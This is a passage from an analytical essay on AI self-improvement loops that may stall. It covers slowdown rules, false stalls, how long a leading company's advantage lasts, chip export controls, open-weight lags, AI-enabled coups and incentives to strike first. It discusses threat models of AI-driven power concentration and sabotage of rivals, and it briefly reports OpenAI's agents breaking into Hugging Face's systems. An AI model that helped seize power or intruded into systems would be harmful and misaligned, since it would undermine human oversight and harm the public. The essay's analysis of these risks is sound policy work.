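Rules to slow the loop may seem unnecessary if it will probably stall by itself. Erdil and Barnett's preferred elasticity implies a stall by about three doublings, and Davidson and Houlden's ranges imply that about 40% of loops stall before ten. In those cases, waits and limits would delay useful technology without preventing any disaster. Chan and colleagues add that governments could abuse the power to impose them, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one.

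The usual reply is that needless rules would delay progress by some months and could then be repealed, whereas the harm from lacking necessary rules may be permanent. Waiting until the need is clear would be too late, because Chan and colleagues expect a burst to outpace ordinary lawmaking. If the rules delay progress by six months, and losing control would be as bad as a 100-year delay, the rules are worth having as long as they reduce the chance of losing control by more than half a percentage point.

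This reasoning is incomplete, because taken alone it would justify a delay of any length if the disaster were bad enough. Häggström accepts something close to this conclusion and wants companies to stop even if their rivals don't. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Delay also does irreversible harm, since some patients would die waiting for treatments that faster research would have produced.

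A better reply is that a rule can apply only when progress is fast. For example, it could limit progress to twice the old pace, or about 6.6 doublings a year. A loop with r at 0.5 and an eightfold initial speed-up stalls after three doublings, which take about five months, and the limit would add less than a month. In the loop whose r starts at 1.2 and falls, the limit would stretch the first ten doublings from seven months to 18. The rule would therefore cause little delay if the loop stalled early and much more if it didn't. Reports and audits would be a burden in either case, but they would also help show whether the loop was stalling.

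### False stalls

Governments and companies would be tempted to drop their rules once progress slowed, but the slowdown might not last. Ord notes that small differences near the threshold can completely change how a self-improvement loop behaves, while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. A single discovery could speed up a loop that appears to have faded. Ho and Berg estimate, for example, that the shift to reasoning models was worth about three doublings.

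More hardware could also end a stall caused by a shortage of experimental compute. Progress might then be faster than expected, because AI researchers would have built up a backlog of untested ideas. A deliberate pause could create a similar backlog, which Häggström's 84-day calculation leaves out.

Suppose a self-improvement loop stalls after six doublings. The company declares self-improvement over and moves its safety staff to other work, and the government stops requiring reports. Eighteen months later, new data centres give the company four times as much computing power. That adds two doublings, and the backlog of ideas adds three more within weeks. The company now has systems five doublings beyond any that people have assessed, with much less oversight than before the stall.

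A company could check for one kind of false stall by temporarily giving a research team far more compute. If the team's progress picked up, a shortage of compute was probably the cause, and the stall would end when enough chips arrived. No such test can show whether someone is about to find a better method. Tying rules to measured pace and capability, and continuing the reports and audits through the slow period, would therefore be safer. The reports and audits would be hard to sustain for years, especially for a company whose rivals had stopped theirs.

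## What a stall means for rival companies and states

The first company to go through a burst would pull ahead of its competitors, and a stall would give them a chance to catch up. The size and length of its lead would depend on how far the burst went before stalling, how fast it was, and how close the competitors were when it started.

### The arithmetic of a lead

At the old pace of tenfold a year, a rival four months behind trails by about 1.1 doublings. Suppose the leader gains ten doublings in four months, then stalls and returns to the old pace. The rival spends those four months reaching the level where the leader's burst began, so the gap peaks at ten doublings. If the rival can then run the same burst, it gains ten doublings over the next four months while the leader gains 1.1. Eight months after the leader's burst began, the gap is back to 1.1.

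The rival is always four months behind, so the gap in doublings is the progress the leader made in the last four months. That gap is large during a burst and small after a stall. The table shows variations on this example. In all of them except the slow burst, the leader gains 2.5 doublings a month until it stalls.

| Case | Largest gap, in doublings | Months with a gap above five | Gap after both bursts |
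|---|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings in 4 months, rival 4 months behind | 10 | 4½ | 1.1 |
| Slow burst: ten doublings in a year | 3.3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Early stall: three doublings in five weeks | 3.8 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Late stall: 20 doublings in 8 months | 10 | 8½ | 1.1 |
| Rival 8 months behind | 11 | 9½ | 2.2 |
| Rival with a third of the leader's hardware | 10 | 7 to 11 | 2.2 to 3.3 |

The slow burst of self-improvement ends at the same level as the fast one but gives the leader only a third of the advantage. If the stall comes after 20 doublings instead of 10, the lead lasts longer but is no bigger, because the rival starts its own burst halfway through the leader's.

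If progress accelerates, a later stall makes the lead bigger, because most of the doublings come near the end. In the loop that Chan and colleagues work through, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. A rival four months behind would trail by at most about five doublings if that loop stalled after ten, and by at most about 14 if it stalled after 20.

The last row of the table uses Davidson's guess that tripling a company's compute would make a burst two or three times as fast but hardly any larger. If that is right, a rival with a third of the chips would need 8 to 12 months for the same ten doublings, while the leader would keep improving at the old pace.

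### What would break the pattern

All these cases assume that the rival can find the same improvements by itself and that the leader lets it. Secrecy could make the first assumption false. Today, companies behind the leader can study its released models and published research. If the leader stopped releasing and publishing when its burst began, a rival that normally takes four months to match a public model might take much longer to match one it had never seen.

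Theft would shorten the lead. A rival that stole the leader's model at the peak would gain most of the ten doublings in a day, although its own chips would still limit how many copies it could run. A model stolen after the stall would also keep its value longer than one stolen in the middle of the burst, which the leader would surpass by five doublings within two months.

A rival could also copy a released model by distillation, which means training its own model on the released model's answers. Distillation requires access to the model, so it would help rivals most if the leader made a large release after its progress stalled.

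The leader could also use its advantage to hold others back, for example by buying up chips, lobbying for rules that only it could meet, or sabotaging rivals' computers. In the first case, the leader is more than five doublings ahead for four and a half months. Buying and lobbying may take longer than that, but sabotage could be quick. If the leader can set its rival back by a month every month, the gap never closes, even after the leader's own burst ends.

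A leader could also give up much of its lead by delaying the use of its new models. A 90-day wait for each model, the upper end of Amodei's proposal, could erase up to three quarters of a four-month lead if the rival did not also wait.

### How far behind the followers are now

The best public evidence on these lags comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

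Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, between January and May 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, which may explain part of the difference.

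The lag seems to be longer in computer security, where a lead may matter most, than Raschka's overall figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar range of four to seven months from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind on offensive tasks, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. If so, rivals that catch up by copying may catch up more in some areas than in others.

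At the old pace, lags of three to eight months equal between one and two doublings. In the ten-doubling burst, a 93-day lag would grow to between seven and eight doublings, and an eight-month lag to 11. The leading American companies are closer to one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all released between February and April 2026, scored within about two points of each other on Epoch AI's index. That gap is less than half a doubling, and the same burst would widen it to about four doublings.

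These comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag behind a company's best internal system is therefore probably longer, and it would grow if the company kept more systems internal during a burst.

### Why chips decide more after a stall

A company can make up for having fewer chips with better software. If its software is four times as efficient as its rival's, but the rival has four times as many chips, the two are level. If both then reach the same software ceiling, the rival is two doublings ahead, and the company can close that gap only by getting more hardware.

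A tenfold advantage in chips equals about 3.3 doublings. That is more than the whole gain from a burst that stalls after three doublings, but only a third of the temporary gap in the ten-doubling example. Hardware leads are smaller than the largest software leads, but they don't disappear when the rival discovers the same ideas. They can also widen by a doubling every year if one country's computing power grows fourfold a year and another's twofold.

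A burst of self-improvement that lasts a few months runs almost entirely on chips that companies already own. A government that restricted exports after noticing the burst would have little effect on it, though the sales it had allowed or blocked in earlier years could determine who went first and how fast. After a stall, new restrictions have time to work, but a long plateau also gives the restricted country time to build its own chip industry with help from the AI it already has.

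### The current export rules

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, with varying strictness. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, loosened them in January 2026. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that BIS now reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, provided that sellers meet security requirements. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that foreign-made chips would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for the required testing.

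In November BIS (2026) also announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits on shipments by renting computing power in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 19 if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H200 has a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach it. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American companies there.

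The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on exporting the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A stall late in a burst would make the loss of the weight controls more important, because a finished model could then be worth more than years of chip shipments and would take far less time to send.

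Congress may further restrict chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supports adding stricter limits to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), one measure would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. At the old pace, AI gains five doublings in that time. In the growth model whose r starts at 1.2 and falls, the first ten doublings take less than half that time, so the ban could outlast the most important part of a burst.

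### Who gains from a lead

A short lead matters in the long run only if the leader can use it to do something lasting. Davidson and colleagues argue that who gains depends on which feedback loop drives progress. A burst of software progress favours whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms. Most of the computing power and leading developers are in the United States, so a large enough burst could concentrate power there or even in a single company.

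When progress depends on better chips, more countries have influence over it. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have companies that the chip industry relies on. When progress depends on building more factories, power spreads further, to places such as China and the Gulf states that can expand their industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian countries may do well at this stage, partly because they may be able to keep savings rates higher.

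It is unclear how many doublings would put a company far enough ahead to dominate. Three are very unlikely to be enough, since rivals would be less than four doublings behind and would catch up within months. A stall after ten would give the company a large but brief lead, and it would then need suppliers and industries it did not control. To keep its power, it would have to turn its lead into something durable, such as ownership of those industries. This would be easier after 20 doublings, when the hardware loops might take over without a pause.

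A group trying to take over its own country needs an advantage over the institutions that could stop it, but not necessarily over foreign rivals. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could help a small group seize power. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to influence key decision-makers. Later, once AI did much of the state's work, anyone seizing power would need the cooperation of fewer people.

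Taking control of a government through secret influence requires a lead, but the lead could be short, because a group that has control no longer needs to stay ahead. It is hard to guess how many doublings this would take. If AI stays much better at research than at dealing with people, as Reed expects, even ten doublings might make it little more persuasive.

The other route to autocracy may not require a burst of rapid self-improvement. AI that could do the work of officials and soldiers would be enough, and a government could spend years putting it in place. A stall after three doublings would not prevent this. It would give legislators time to require that AI in government obey the law rather than an individual, but it would also give would-be autocrats time to prepare.

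### Reasons to strike first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about how states might respond to a rival's bid for dominance in AI, including by sabotaging its projects. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expect this may threaten or take action beforehand.

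This argument depends on how many doublings the rival expects. A state that expected its competitor to stall after three would have little reason to risk a war. One that expected 20 might see the coming months as its last chance to act, and it would be just as dangerous even if the burst went on to stall after four. In the ten-doubling example, the gap passes five doublings less than two months after the burst begins, so the rival's government would have to decide within weeks, using evidence that can't show where the burst will end.

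A brief lead could be enough in computer warfare, because a new attack doesn't have to be manufactured. Gaining that lead may not even require a burst of self-improvement. AISI reports that two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. A brief lead would help less with new missiles or drones, because a country four months ahead in designing them could not build many before its rival had designs of its own.

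If export controls left a rival with a third of the leader's chips, the rival would be more than five doublings behind for up to 11 months instead of four and a half. This would strengthen the leader's position but also give the rival more reason to act early. Reliable evidence that the burst had stalled would reduce the pressure to do so. The leader's own claim would not be enough, since a company or state that wanted to avoid sabotage would say it had stalled whether or not it had.

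### The case that the balance will hold

Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the spread of technology could keep any one actor from dominating, and that progress in fields where defenders have the advantage could make the world more stable. Recent history gives the first point some support. Raschka finds that several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. If that continued after a stall, much of the world would have the leader's abilities within a year, and the leader could stay ahead only through ordinary progress. But developers might stop releasing such capable models if they decided they were too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

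Open models can also help with defence. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

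A short lag therefore limits what the leader can do to everyone else, but it also gives defenders less time before criminals have the same tools. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. With a four-month lag, defenders normally have to prepare for about one doubling, but after the burst in the example they would have to prepare for ten.

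If self-improvement stalls after three doublings, the case for a lasting balance is strong, because rivals never fall far behind and defenders face AI abilities not much greater than those they already know. The case is much weaker if self-improvement accelerates and stalls only after 20 doublings. A rival four months behind could then trail by 14 doublings, or about four years of AI progress, and its chance of catching up would depend on what the leader did in those four months.
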